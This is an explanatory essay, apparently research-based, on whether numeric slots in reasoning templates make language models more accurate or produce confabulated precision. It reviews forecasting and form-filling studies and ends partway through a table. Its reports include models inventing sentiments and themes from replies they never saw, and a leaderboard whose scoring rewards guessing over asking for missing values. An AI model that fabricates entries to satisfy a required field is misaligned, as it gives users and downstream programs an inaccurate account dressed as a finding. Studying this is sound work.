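# Structured reasoning templates and unjustified numbers in language models

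## What does such a template ask for, and when is a number justified?

A structured reasoning template is a prompt or output format with named slots that a language model must fill before or alongside its answer. Some slots take text, such as a summary of the evidence. Others are quantitative fields, which accept only a number or a range, such as a probability, a confidence score, or an interval. Developers use these templates in forecasting agents and in programs that read a model's output without a person in between.

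A language model can write a number to two decimal places even when it has no grounds for one. Confabulated precision means giving a number that is more exact than the model's knowledge or prompt can support. Numeric fields in a reasoning template may make a model's answers more accurate, or they may mostly produce confabulated precision. The effect depends a good deal on the kind of number and the template's design.

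### A filled template

Take an invented case. A city is waiting for a new bridge, and a planner wants to know whether it will open on time.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the bridge open to traffic by 30 June? |
| Prior | 10% |
| Evidence 1 | The contractor finished the deck ahead of schedule. Likelihood ratio: 4 |
| Evidence 2 | The city has booked the load test for May. Likelihood ratio: 3 |
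| Evidence 3 | The bus company has printed a summer timetable with a route over the bridge. Likelihood ratio: 2 |
| Final probability | 73% |
| Interval | 60% to 85% |

The prior is the probability before anyone considers the evidence at hand. Here it might come from the record of similar bridges, one in ten of which opened by the date first announced. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The 4 beside the deck means that an early deck is four times as common among punctual bridges as among late ones (say 80% against 20%), not that the bridge is now four times as likely to open on time.

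Bayes' rule combines these numbers, and it is easiest to apply in odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1:9. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

With several pieces of evidence, one multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn. The early deck raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, or 31%. The load test raises them to 12:9, or 57%, and the timetable raises them to 24:9, which is 24 out of 33, or about 73%. This final figure is the posterior, the probability after combining the prior with all the evidence. The first step can be confirmed by counting 100 such bridges, of which 10 are on time and 90 are late. The deck is early for 8 of the on-time bridges and 18 of the late ones, and 8:18 equals 4:9.

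Multiplying the three ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. The bus company may have printed its timetable because it heard about the load test, in which case the 73% includes some of the same evidence twice.

This arithmetic does not produce the interval. If each ratio were one lower (3, 2 and 1), the answer would be 40%. If each were one higher (5, 4 and 3), it would be 87%. Someone looking at a bus timetable probably could not rule out errors of that size in the ratios, yet the stated interval is much narrower than 40% to 87%.

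Working systems use the same kind of template. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent called AuditForecast that must return a base probability, a list of factors with an "odds multiplier" for each, and a final probability. In a May 2026 run using OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the agent estimated the probability that Apple's share price would close above $300 on 19 May. It took an overnight price of $296.71 and a daily volatility of 1.53%, assumed no drift, and computed a base probability of 0.236. It then multiplied the odds by 0.85 for weak index futures, 0.78 for the price's repeated failure to stay above $300, and 1.12 for good earnings and a buyback. This gave a final probability of 0.19, and the price did not close above $300.

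Designs differ in how they get a likelihood out of the model. Cao and colleagues have it write the multiplier directly. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the model rates how typical the evidence would be if the answer were yes, using an integer from 0 to 10, and then does the same for no. In *LEAP*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mostly have the model choose a verbal label for how strongly the evidence supports each option, and a fixed rule, whose numbers were set by people, turns the label into a likelihood.

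### Why people write them

The usual alternative is prose with a probability at the end. On the Apple question, OpenAI's o3-deep-research listed points for and against, assumed that daily moves have a standard deviation of about 1%, estimated a 30 to 40% chance of the required 0.7% rise, and gave a final forecast of 0.45. A normal distribution with that standard deviation gives about 24%. The model also didn't explain how it got from 30–40% to 0.45. A reader can catch the mismatch with 24% only because the model stated its assumption. Cao and colleagues want such assumptions stated every time, and each factor's contribution given as a separate number that someone can dispute. Chen and colleagues add that a user can then remove one item and recompute the forecast.

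Templates are also used to make a model start from base rates. People who forecast well tend to begin with how often similar things happen. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) takes this advice from Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's work on forecasting and turns it into a prompt. The model must consider "the historical frequency of similar events" before looking at the details of the case, then adjust from there. Chen and colleagues go further and estimate the prior in a call where the model sees none of the evidence, because evidence that had already influenced the prior would be counted twice.

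Software may also need a number. A program that alerts the planner when the probability passes 70% can't use "fairly likely". OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* shows the general method. A schema, a machine-readable description of the form, lists "steps" and "final_answer" as required, and the model's output has to fit it. OpenAI's documentation, as a user quotes it in the forum thread *API rejects valid JSON schema*, makes every field compulsory but lets the developer allow null as an entry. Null is an escape value that lets the model decline to fill the field.

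Small errors matter when someone acts on a number. If the third likelihood ratio were 1.5 instead of 2, the estimate for the bridge would be 67%, and the planner would not hear about it.

### Scoring numbers against outcomes

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70 of every 100 events it gives a 70% chance should occur. But a model can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If one in ten bridges in a region opens on time, a model that gives every bridge a 10% chance of doing so is perfectly calibrated, even though its estimates don't help identify which bridges will be late.

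The Brier score also rewards forecasts that distinguish events that happen from events that don't. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25. By comparison, market prices scored 0.149 on the 562 questions that Cao and colleagues took from the prediction market Polymarket, all of which resolved within a week of the forecast.

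Researchers often report expected calibration error for answers that come with confidence scores. They group answers with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting by group size. Suppose a model answers 60 questions at 90% confidence and gets 45 right. Its accuracy is 75%, so the gap is 15 points. It answers another 40 at 60% confidence and gets 26 right. Its accuracy on these is 65%, so the gap is 5 points. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 points.

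Coverage is the share of stated intervals that contain the true value. If a model gives 90% intervals for the lengths of 20 rivers and 12 of them contain the real length, coverage is 60% when it should be 90%. Width matters too, since an interval from one metre to a million kilometres contains the length of every river. Coverage can't be checked for the bridge's interval of 60% to 85%, because the bridge will either open on time or not, and neither outcome is a value between 60% and 85%.

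### Five tests of a number

These scores test whether numbers prove accurate over many cases. This test matters most to anyone who acts on the final probability, but it can't be run on a single bridge, because 73% is compatible with either outcome. Likelihood ratios are even harder to test, since no single outcome can be compared directly with a ratio of 4. Cao and colleagues tried to address this by having a second model reconstruct what had happened to the market after each forecast and then rate the multipliers. On GPT-5.4's stock forecasts, it rated 73% of the directions correct and 66% of the magnitudes well calibrated, with overstated multipliers considerably more common than understated ones. These ratings are weaker evidence than a Brier score because the second model had access to the outcomes.

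Another test is coherence, which is whether a number agrees with the model's other numbers. A model that gives a 73% chance of the bridge opening by 30 June should give 27% to its not opening by then, and at least 73% to its opening by 31 July. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) sets up this check by pairing questions from the benchmark ForecastBench with their complements and with versions that shift the threshold. The model must answer each with "exactly one decimal number". Incoherence proves that at least one of the numbers is wrong, but coherence does little to show that they are right.

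Repeating the question is an easy and often revealing way to test a model's number. If the model gives a likelihood ratio of 4 on one run and 1.5 on the next, the ratio can't support much. Chen and colleagues can send the same piece of evidence to the model several times and reduce its weight where the answers disagree. The test is useful only if the model's settings allow its answers to vary. *From Prompts to Posteriors* sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0.7. Schoenegger and colleagues set theirs to 0 to reduce variation, and at 0 a model tends to repeat its answer whether or not it has good grounds for it.

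A fourth test is whether someone can trace the number to a source or a calculation. Apple's base probability passes because anyone with the price, the volatility and a table of the normal distribution can get 0.236. No one can trace the multipliers this way. For example, the agent called the failure to hold above $300 a "moderate" point for "no" and wrote 0.78 without explaining why it wasn't 0.7 or 0.9.

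Even a recorded formula can mislead. For a baseball game between Seattle and St. Louis, AuditForecast recorded the teams' winning percentages (0.423 and 0.583), a standard formula for converting them into a win probability, and a base probability of 0.47 for Seattle. With those inputs, the formula gives 0.34. The agent mentioned "shrinkage toward .500", a sensible correction early in a season, but did not record how much it applied. To reach 0.47, it must have moved both percentages about four fifths of the way to .500. With 0.34 as the base, its final forecast would have been 43% instead of 56%. Seattle won. The example supports Cao and colleagues' case for auditability, since prose would probably have hidden the gap between the formula's result and the recorded base probability. It also shows that a filled "reasoning" slot does not guarantee that the number came from the reasoning.

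Finally, does the answer depend on the number? In the bridge template, removing the deck lowers the result to 40%, and removing the timetable gives 57%. Chen and colleagues run this leave-one-out calculation for every piece of evidence, and a program outside the model does the arithmetic, so the result must depend on the numbers. In AuditForecast, the agent fills in the final probability itself. Cao and colleagues instruct it to do the multiplication in code, but the schema would accept any number, so a model that settled on its answer early could fill in the other fields without using them to reach it.

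A number can pass some of these tests and fail others. If a model gave every bridge a 0.7 chance of opening on time and a 0.3 chance of not doing so, its numbers would be repeatable and perfectly coherent. But if only one bridge in ten opened on time, its Brier score would be 0.45, far worse than if it had written 0.5 throughout. Similarly, a base rate copied accurately from records of the wrong kind of bridge is traceable but useless. Numbers that fail a test can still help. Nobody can trace multipliers like the 0.78, yet adding them slightly improved GPT-5.4's Brier score, from 0.0980 to 0.0938, on 369 questions about whether some value would pass a threshold.

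### Should thin evidence get a single number?

All five tests assume that a single number is the right kind of answer, but philosophers disagree about that. Adam Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, describes a stranger who pulls objects out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish, a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. As the probability that the next object will be toothpaste, 54% seems no better than 18% or 91%, and more computing power wouldn't help, because the problem lies in the evidence.

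The philosopher James Joyce, in "A Defense of Imprecise Credences" (2010), holds that such evidence calls for a range, or more exactly the whole set of probability functions that the evidence leaves open. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, illustrates this with three urns of 100 marbles. The first holds 50 black and 50 white, so the probability of drawing black is 0.5. The second holds black and white in an unknown ratio. There is no information about the colours in the third. Splitting the probability evenly across the possibilities for the third urn gives 1/2 if they are "black" and "not black", but 1/11 if they are the eleven basic colour words of English. On Joyce's view, giving an exact figure for the second or third urn means acting on evidence one doesn't have.

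Elga replies that imprecise probabilities seem to permit bad decisions. Suppose someone offers two bets, one right after the other, on whether it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees $5. Anyone with a precise probability of rain will accept at least one, since A is attractive below 60% and B above 40%. But for someone whose probability is the range from 10% to 80%, each bet looks optional, so it seems permissible to turn down both and miss the guaranteed $5. One could require people to bet on the midpoint of their range, here 45%, but that brings back an exact number that the evidence was too thin to support. Elga also rejects rules that oblige someone who refuses A to take B, because for a person who cares only about money, B offers the same prospects whether or not they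 took A. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) answer that someone with imprecise probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions.

If Elga is right, a required single-number field has the correct form, but the argument gives no reason to trust the particular number a model enters. Elga's thesis concerns perfectly rational agents, and Elga says that more than one probability may be permissible on the same evidence. One model could write 54% for the toothpaste and another 18% without either breaking the rule.

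If Joyce is right, the field forces the model to overstate what the evidence shows whenever that evidence is thin. The field also erases a distinction that the planner might care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a coin that has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses with a coin nobody has tossed. A single field can read 0.5 for both. Defenders of precise probabilities reply that the difference lies in how far each 0.5 would move after one more toss. That is a fair answer in theory, but a form with only one field can't record that difference.

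AuditForecast's schema requires a single number for the base probability, even where no quantitative model applies and the agent must estimate it from a qualitative assessment. A designer persuaded by Joyce would accept a range, or an escape value such as "insufficient evidence". But a range's endpoints can be as confabulated as any point estimate, since nothing about the jellyfish favours 10% to 80% over 15% to 75%. Vallinder raises a further objection, belief inertia. If the starting set includes everything that meagre evidence allows, the range for some propositions will stay the same however much evidence arrives. The designer must also decide in advance what the program that alerts the planner at 70% should do when the field reads "10% to 80%".

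## Does a required field make a model answer without evidence?

An escape value only helps if models use it. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested whether they do by asking questions that can't be answered from the input. The main set has 40 social media posts on subjects such as health, city planning and parenting. Each post includes engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply. The model has to describe how people are reacting, so anything definite it reports about their mood is invented.

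Each model answered in three formats. The first was prose, two to four sentences long. The second was a form in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with an escape value for every field. The model could enter "insufficient_evidence" where it had to choose from a fixed list, and null in place of a quotation or a list of themes. The third was a form that required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction, with no escape values. Code scored both forms by checking whether the model had entered anything other than an escape value. Another language model judged the prose, and a second judge agreed with it 93% of the time.

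The table gives the share of trials in which each model invented an answer.

| Model | Prose | Form with escape values | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
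| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |

The first nine models are open-weight, which means anyone can download them, and the number in each name is roughly the model's size in billions of parameters. Most of the percentages are based on 40 trials each, so a score of 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as 91%. Usman, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, used the four commercial models through their makers' command-line tools, which may add their own instructions.

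The form had its clearest effect on GPT-5.5. The model invented a reaction in all 40 answers with required fields, in one of 40 prose answers, and in none when it had escape values. With required fields, for instance, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had not seen.

Ten of the thirteen models invented a reaction 100% of the time on the required form, but for most of them the form explains little of this. The nine open-weight models already invented one in 91% of their prose answers, on average. GPT-5.5 is the only model in the table that went from almost never inventing a reaction in prose to always inventing one on the form.

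The required form's list of sentiments also doesn't include "unknown", so any reply that fits the form counts as an invention, and a model can avoid inventing an answer only by breaking the format. The 100% therefore measures how often models obey the form. That is useful to know because developers do write forms like this, but the column on escape values better shows what a model does when it has a choice.

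### How often models take the way out

GPT-5.5 used the escape values in every trial, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 91%. Eight of the nine open-weight models invented an answer in 92% to 100% of trials. The ninth, Gemma 4 26B, did so in 60%, well below its 88% in prose, so Usman slightly overstates the result in writing that all nine ignored the escape values.

Usman also ran five of the open-weight models with enforced decoding, in which software blocks every token (a word or piece of a word) that doesn't fit the form. The escape values remained available, but the models invented an answer in all 203 trials and never used an escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. They used one 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy. In those cases, the form typically had a positive sentiment, three themes and a made-up comment, followed by "insufficient_evidence"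 for controversy.

Usman concludes that the models notice the option and decline to use it when it would leave them without an answer. Twelve entries, nine of them from Qwen2.5 7B, are little evidence for that. The same five models invented reactions in 82% to 100% of their prose answers, so they may have treated the post as evidence of how people felt about it.

Enforcing a format can make a small model less likely to decline. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) gave three Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters a request and a list of ten unsuitable software tools, with instructions to answer "None" if no tool fit. Lee compared free generation with decoding that allowed only the ten names and "None", in both English and Korean. The restriction lowered the share of correct refusals in four of the six combinations of model and language, by as much as 29.5 percentage points, and clearly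 raised it in none. When the list did contain a suitable tool, the same restriction improved accuracy in all six.

Part of the damage came from cutting the answer to one line. Lee found that, with the smallest model in Korean, stopping after one line lowered the score by 20 points and restricting the vocabulary then raised it by 19.5. The restriction mostly helped by making answers readable, since 545 of the 698 refusals it changed from wrong to right had previously contained no readable answer.

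A plainly worded option to report no evidence can work much better with a stronger model. In *Depth and Autonomy*, Sanaei and Rajabzadeh (2025) asked GPT-5 to find evidence of support for bicameralism (a two-chamber legislature) in a seventh-century letter of advice to a governor of Egypt. The letter contains none. When told to give 1 to 10 pieces of evidence, GPT-5 gave an average of 7.36 over 50 runs. When also told that it could say "There is no evidence for that!", it gave none in 49 runs and eight pieces in the other.

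Another version of the experiment asked for 0 to 10 items, which made zero a legitimate answer. GPT-5 still produced 5.26 items on average, but it produced none when the prompt included the extra sentence telling it that it could decline. Allowing zero was therefore much less effective than telling the model it could decline. This matters for numeric fields, where a designer might assume that a scale starting at zero already lets the model decline. However, the experiment didn't include a text that does support bicameralism, so it can't show whether the extra sentence would also make GPT-5 overlook good evidence.

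### Why the quotation stayed honest

Usman repeated the main test on 20 customer support tickets. Each ticket lists details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but has "call audio not transcribed" in place of the customer's words. GPT-5.5 again invented something in every trial with required fields, but never when it answered in prose or could use escape values.

The separate fields explain more than the total. GPT-5.5 invented the customer's sentiment, which it had to choose from a fixed list, 20 times out of 20. It invented entries in the list of complaints three times. It never invented a quotation, and wrote "no quote available" in that field instead. (The paper's abstract says that GPT-5.5 "quotes customers it never heard", which this count contradicts.)

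According to Usman, a fixed list has no room for a disclaimer, as a text field does. In one case, GPT-5.5 entered "frustrated" based on a high priority and three earlier contacts. The guess was plausible, and in prose the model could have written that the customer was probably frustrated, but in the form it looks exactly like a finding from a transcript.

But the two fields also differ in what they ask for. Making up someone's exact words is a more obvious fault than guessing their mood, and GPT-5.5 might have been more careful with the quotation for that reason alone. A free-text field for sentiment would separate the two explanations, but Usman doesn't report trying one.

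Usman checked that the models weren't just being cautious. When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every required field correctly in all 20 trials.

### An instruction against the form

Usman tested an instruction that forbade the model to infer sentiment and told it to say so when there was no reaction data. When models answered in prose, with an earlier wording of the task, the instruction cut the rate of invented answers from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference to four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5, which still invented an answer every time. Phi-4 went from always inventing an answer to entering null everywhere, and Claude Opus 4.8 avoided inventing answers with or without the instruction.

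With only 10 trials per model, the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Even so, the result should concern a team that has tested its instructions in prose and then switches to JSON. Usman describes it as the schema outranking the instruction, but the model couldn't have obeyed both, because the schema required a sentiment that the instruction prohibited. Escape values remove that conflict, and for GPT-5.5 they had already reduced invention to zero without any instruction.

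### Is obeying the format a hard rule?

Usman hypothesizes that developers train models to treat keeping to a format as a hard constraint and admitting ignorance as a soft preference, so models follow the format when the two conflict. The paper includes no training experiment to test this directly. Its main evidence on training is the differences among three Claude models.

On the social media posts with required fields, Haiku 4.5 broke the format in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it could not fill in the form honestly. Sonnet 4.6 invented answers in 90% of trials. Opus 4.8 refused in 39 of 53 trials and invented answers in about 7. Usman argues that resistance comes from training rather than scale, since the smallest and largest models resisted while the middle one did not. That seems plausible, but the models also come from different releases, so they differ in more than size.

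The Claude results fit less well with the idea of a hard rule. Haiku invented a reaction in 55% of its prose answers and 58% of its forms with escape values, but in none of its forms without them, where a hard rule in favour of the format should have raised the rate. Sonnet already invented a reaction in 98% of its prose answers, so the form could barely raise the rate. On the support tickets without a transcript, Sonnet refused to fill in the required form all 20 times.

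Usman suggests that safety training may teach models to treat inventing a single customer's statements as a harm, but describing a group as summary. If so, Sonnet overrides what it learned about formats when the invention looks serious enough. Only GPT-5.5 behaves as the hard-rule explanation predicts, admitting ignorance whenever the form allows it and complying when the form doesn't. People also give opinions on invented topics when surveyed about them.

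Refusing also causes a problem, because a program that expects JSON can't read Haiku's explanation and may well crash. On the tickets, Opus instead returned valid JSON of its own design, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. The program would still fail, but a developer could see why from the response.

There is better evidence that some incentives favour acting over asking. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tests how well models use software tools. In two of its four categories of multi-turn tasks, something the model needs is missing at one point, such as the name of the stock the user wants to buy. Under the task definition, the model should ask. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Asking Earns Nothing* that the scoring program skips that turn, so the model gets no credit for asking and no penalty there for guessing.

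Liu and Han then added one line telling GPT-5.4 not to ask. On the tasks with a missing value, the model went ahead with an action in 22.8% of incomplete turns, up from 11.4%, and its official score rose from 31.5% to 45.0%. Using this score to choose between models or training methods would reward guessing, though Liu and Han don't show that a developer has done so.

The same work also tested models that were free to reply in prose instead. Liu and Han compared 223 pairs of requests that were alike except that one version lacked a value or a tool. GPT-5.4 held back from making the requested change, such as placing an order, in 78.0% of the incomplete cases, and six other models did so in 52% to 67%. GPT-5.4 also attempted the change in 83.4% of the complete cases, so it was not just reluctant to act. Even without a required form, all seven models went ahead fairly often when they lacked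 something they needed.

### Valid forms with wrong values

A model can also fill in a form wrongly when the source contains the answer. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), Singh, Khurdula and colleagues gave 21 models a source, a question and a form to complete. The sources contained the answers, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model will decline to answer. It does show that a valid form is weak evidence that its answers are correct. On text sources, GPT-5.4 produced a valid form 99.97% of the time, but only 48.6% of its forms were right in every field (the averages give complex forms more weight).

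The best model on text, GLM-4.7, got 83.0% of individual values right. The best results were 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on recorded meetings, though the models received both as written text. In a test of three models on the meetings, enforcing the form changed their accuracy on values by only −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

Strict scoring accounts for some of the errors. It marks "United States" wrong if the reference answer is "American", and it marks correct entries wrong if they are in the wrong order. With partial credit for matching words, the best score on the meetings roughly doubles, to 46.4%, which is still poor. Other errors are real. In one meeting, the participants gave a product's target age as 15 to 35, but a model entered "25 to 35". A reader would have no reason to doubt that range from the finished form alone, and a program checking the format would accept it.

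### Do numbers behave like categories?

Usman's forms contain no purely numeric field, so we can only infer how GPT-5.5 would handle one. It would probably fill a required number as readily as it filled a required sentiment, because a number, like a category, leaves no room to add that nobody transcribed the call. Sanaei and Rajabzadeh come closest to testing this, but in their experiment the number was a quota for pieces of evidence, and the model didn't have to supply a figure of its own.

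*Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, a short abstract by Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar, lists "demand for precision" among eight types of confabulation. Three cognitive science students labelled 608 responses from Llama 3.1 8B and found confabulation in 359 (59%). The prompts were meant to provoke confabulation, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. The abstract gives no separate rate for demands for precision, so it supports treating them as a possible trigger but doesn't show how strong a trigger they are.

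Data extraction offers more direct evidence, because the forms often have fields for figures that a document doesn't give. Shah-Mohammadi, Im and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o fill in 38 fields, including price, dimensions, battery capacity and output voltage, for every sensor described in 20 research papers (*Scaling sensor metadata extraction for exposure health using LLMs*). They instructed the model to enter "N/A" for missing information. For the median sensor, GPT-4o invented a value for one of the 38 fields (2.63%). The mean was 3.54%.

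These percentages understate the problem, since a model can invent a missing value only for a field the paper left out. If a paper left out half the fields, one invention would be 1 in 19 missing fields, or about 5%. In a few cases the experts also accepted a value that GPT-4o had inferred and changed their reference answer to match. Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues don't separate numeric fields from the others, so we can't tell from their result whether the problem is worse for numbers.

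*Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) reports a still lower rate for MedGemma 3, an open-weight medical model with 27 billion parameters. The model gave a value where the reference had none in 13 of 1,063 cases, or 1.2%. The denominator again lowers the rate, because it counts every possible combination of variable and value. The model had to support each value it found with a quotation from the patient's notes, which may have helped. But its average sensitivity was only 59.3%, so it missed many values that were there.

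Older results are consistent with this. In May 2024, Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, asked GPT-4o 22 questions about each of 11 trials of exercise to prevent falls, in two separate sessions. It gave false information in 5.2% of its answers, and more often when the paper did not report the item. The two sessions' answers received the same rating 98.2% of the time when the paper contained the information, but only 77.2% when it did not, so asking twice would have exposed some of the invented answers. Phrasing a question as "Does the study collect data on laboratory falls? If yes, ..." did not prevent them entirely.

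All these rates are far below the 100% that GPT-5.5 reached with required fields. The two 2026 extraction systems let the model leave a value out. A model can also probably recognise that a paper gives no price more easily than that a post gives no grounds for judging its readers' mood. None of the three extraction studies compared the same form with and without an escape value, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from the form.

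The scoring method in *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) could help answer this question. It counts a value as a hallucination if the reference is null, and as an omission if the model leaves out something the document contains. However, the paper doesn't report the two rates separately. Valid output fell from 51% to 37% when the researchers switched to the providers' structured output modes. One possible explanation they give is that enforced formats leave a model less room to skip a field or enter null when it runs into difficulty, but many of the failures occurred simply because the providers' systems rejected some of the forms outright.

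A prior or a final forecast is only partly comparable to a missing value. If a ticket contains no transcript, the customer's words are unavailable. But a planner with very little information about a bridge can still give a probability that it will open on time, and on Elga's view a rational planner would have a precise one. "Insufficient evidence" is therefore less clearly the right entry for a forecast, and a scorer couldn't mark every number as invented, as Usman could with every sentiment. Some forecasting prompts rule out that entry by forbidding the model to refuse.

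## Do prior-and-update templates improve forecasts?

In two experiments published in June 2025, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 56 prompts, including one of the prompts that forbid refusal. Forecasts were clearly worse when another prompt had the model state a prior and then revise it one piece of information at a time.

The first experiment used four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Each answered 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. Some questions were about the news, such as whether X would declare bankruptcy. Others came from data series, such as whether a French weather station would be warmer on 15 December than on 8 December. The models had no search tool and saw no news articles. A control prompt only asked for a percentage, and each of the other 37 prompts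 added or changed an instruction.

The Bayesian prompt told the model to start with a prior "based on historical data or general knowledge", update it using information about the particular case, and write a new posterior after each new piece of information. Unlike the bridge template, the prompt had no slot for a likelihood ratio, so a model could go from 30% to 45% without stating an estimate of the evidence's strength.

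In the main analysis, which allows for differences between questions and between models, this prompt raised the Brier score by 0.030 compared with the control. Only one other prompt significantly worsened the score, raising it by 0.033. That prompt had the model write five candidate answers, evaluate them and select the most promising. None of the 37 prompts significantly improved on the control.

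A loss of 0.030 is large for this task, because the four models' average scores, from 0.208 to 0.227, were only 0.023 to 0.042 better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Newer models have a similar margin when they see only the question. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, found that four Claude models beat a predictor using only the base rate by 0.024 to 0.033.

### Prompts that ask for other numbers

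Two prompts asked for a single number before the forecast, either how often similar events had happened in the past or in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur. They improved the Brier score by 0.011 and 0.014 respectively in the main analysis, but differences of that size could easily be chance. In a simpler secondary analysis, the gains were 0.016 and 0.019, and both were statistically significant. The main analysis is more reliable, because the secondary one treated every forecast as independent even though all four models had answered the same 100 questions. When Schoenegger and colleagues combined the two prompts in their second experiment, the gain was only 0.004.

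Several other prompts in the first experiment required intermediate numbers, such as an interval before the forecast, a probability for each period before the deadline, or weights for the base rates of several kinds of similar event. The effects of these prompts ranged from an improvement of 0.008 to a loss of 0.008, and none was significant. Filling in extra numbers therefore doesn't seem to harm forecasts in general or help them much.

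The second experiment compared 18 new prompts with the control on the same 100 questions. It added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It did not include the Bayesian prompt, so it doesn't show whether reasoning models would have performed better with that prompt.

One of the new prompts was a template written by superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The model first rewrote the question as a statement and gave the odds that it was true. It then wrote two or three related statements, gave new odds for the original assuming each related statement in turn was true, and finally gave overall odds. The template worsened the Brier score by 0.023 in the main analysis. In the secondary analysis, it worsened the score by 0.016, which was not significant after correction for the number of prompts tested.

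The superforecasters' template leaves out numbers that the model would need to combine its answers. Suppose the bridge has a 90% chance of opening on time if it passes its load test and a 20% chance if it fails. The overall chance of opening on time is 76% if the bridge has an 80% chance of passing, but 34% if it has a 20% chance of passing. The template includes the 90%, but not the chance of passing or the chance of opening on time after a failed test. A model could easily give too much weight to a development that it has just imagined. The average forecast with this template was 50%, while the models' averages across all the prompts ranged from 41.5% to 44.8%. The imagined developments may have mostly favoured "yes", which would fit this result, but the experiment didn't test that.

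More elaborate templates did no better than the control. In one, produced by Anthropic's automatic prompt improver, the model lists relevant factors, scores the impact of each from 1 to 10 and combines the scores into a preliminary probability. In another, taken from earlier research, the model writes an initial probability, considers whether it is too confident, and then gives a final one. The two templates raised the Brier score by 0.006 and 0.004 respectively, differences that could easily be due to chance.

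### Forbidding refusal and allowing it

The prompt that forbade refusal included instructions to give a probability "UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES" and to use the base rate if the model couldn't answer. These instructions had no measurable effect on accuracy. But the control prompt also included a request for a percentage, and the models seldom refused to give one, so the result doesn't show that asking for a number is harmless.

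The first experiment gives a better idea of what models do when they have a choice, because one of its prompts let them write "No forecast given" if they were unable to forecast for any reason. They used this escape value for about 160 of 400 forecasts, far more often than most of the open-weight models used the escape values in Usman's forms. On the questions they answered, their accuracy was almost the same as with the control prompt.

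This complicates using an escape value to remove unsupported forecasts. The models declined about 40% of the time, but Schoenegger and colleagues don't report whether their forecasts on those questions would have been unusually bad. If they would have been as good as the rest, the escape value only removed usable numbers.

### Why did the Bayesian prompt hurt?

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models may have produced a "superficial mimicry" of Bayesian updating. The models could write a prior and a series of posteriors, but may have lacked the probabilistic reasoning needed to update by the right amount at each step.

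The Bayesian prompt also moved forecasts further from 50%. Their average distance from 50% was 19.9 percentage points, compared with 13.4 for the control prompt, and was the largest for any of the 38 prompts. Moving further from 50% worsens the average score on questions that are close to even. For example, someone who gives a fair coin a 70% chance of heads scores 0.09 if it lands heads and 0.49 if it lands tails, which averages 0.29. Saying 50% would have scored 0.25.

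For any forecast, let d be its distance from 0.5. The Brier score is then:

- 0.25 + d² − d if the forecast was on the right side of 50%
- 0.25 + d² + d if it was on the wrong side

A bold forecast always incurs a penalty of d². It also gains or loses d, depending on the outcome. On fair coins, these gains and losses cancel out on average, leaving only the penalty.

The means and standard deviations that Schoenegger and colleagues published are enough to calculate the average d² for each prompt. The table compares the increase in that average with the actual change in the Brier score. The Brier changes come from the secondary analysis because it uses the raw differences. The figures are approximate because a few forecasts were missing.

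| Prompt | Average distance from 50% | Added cost of boldness | Actual change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13.4 points | – | – |
| Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 points | +0.027 | +0.025 |
| Choose from five candidates | 17.5 points | +0.015 | +0.028 |
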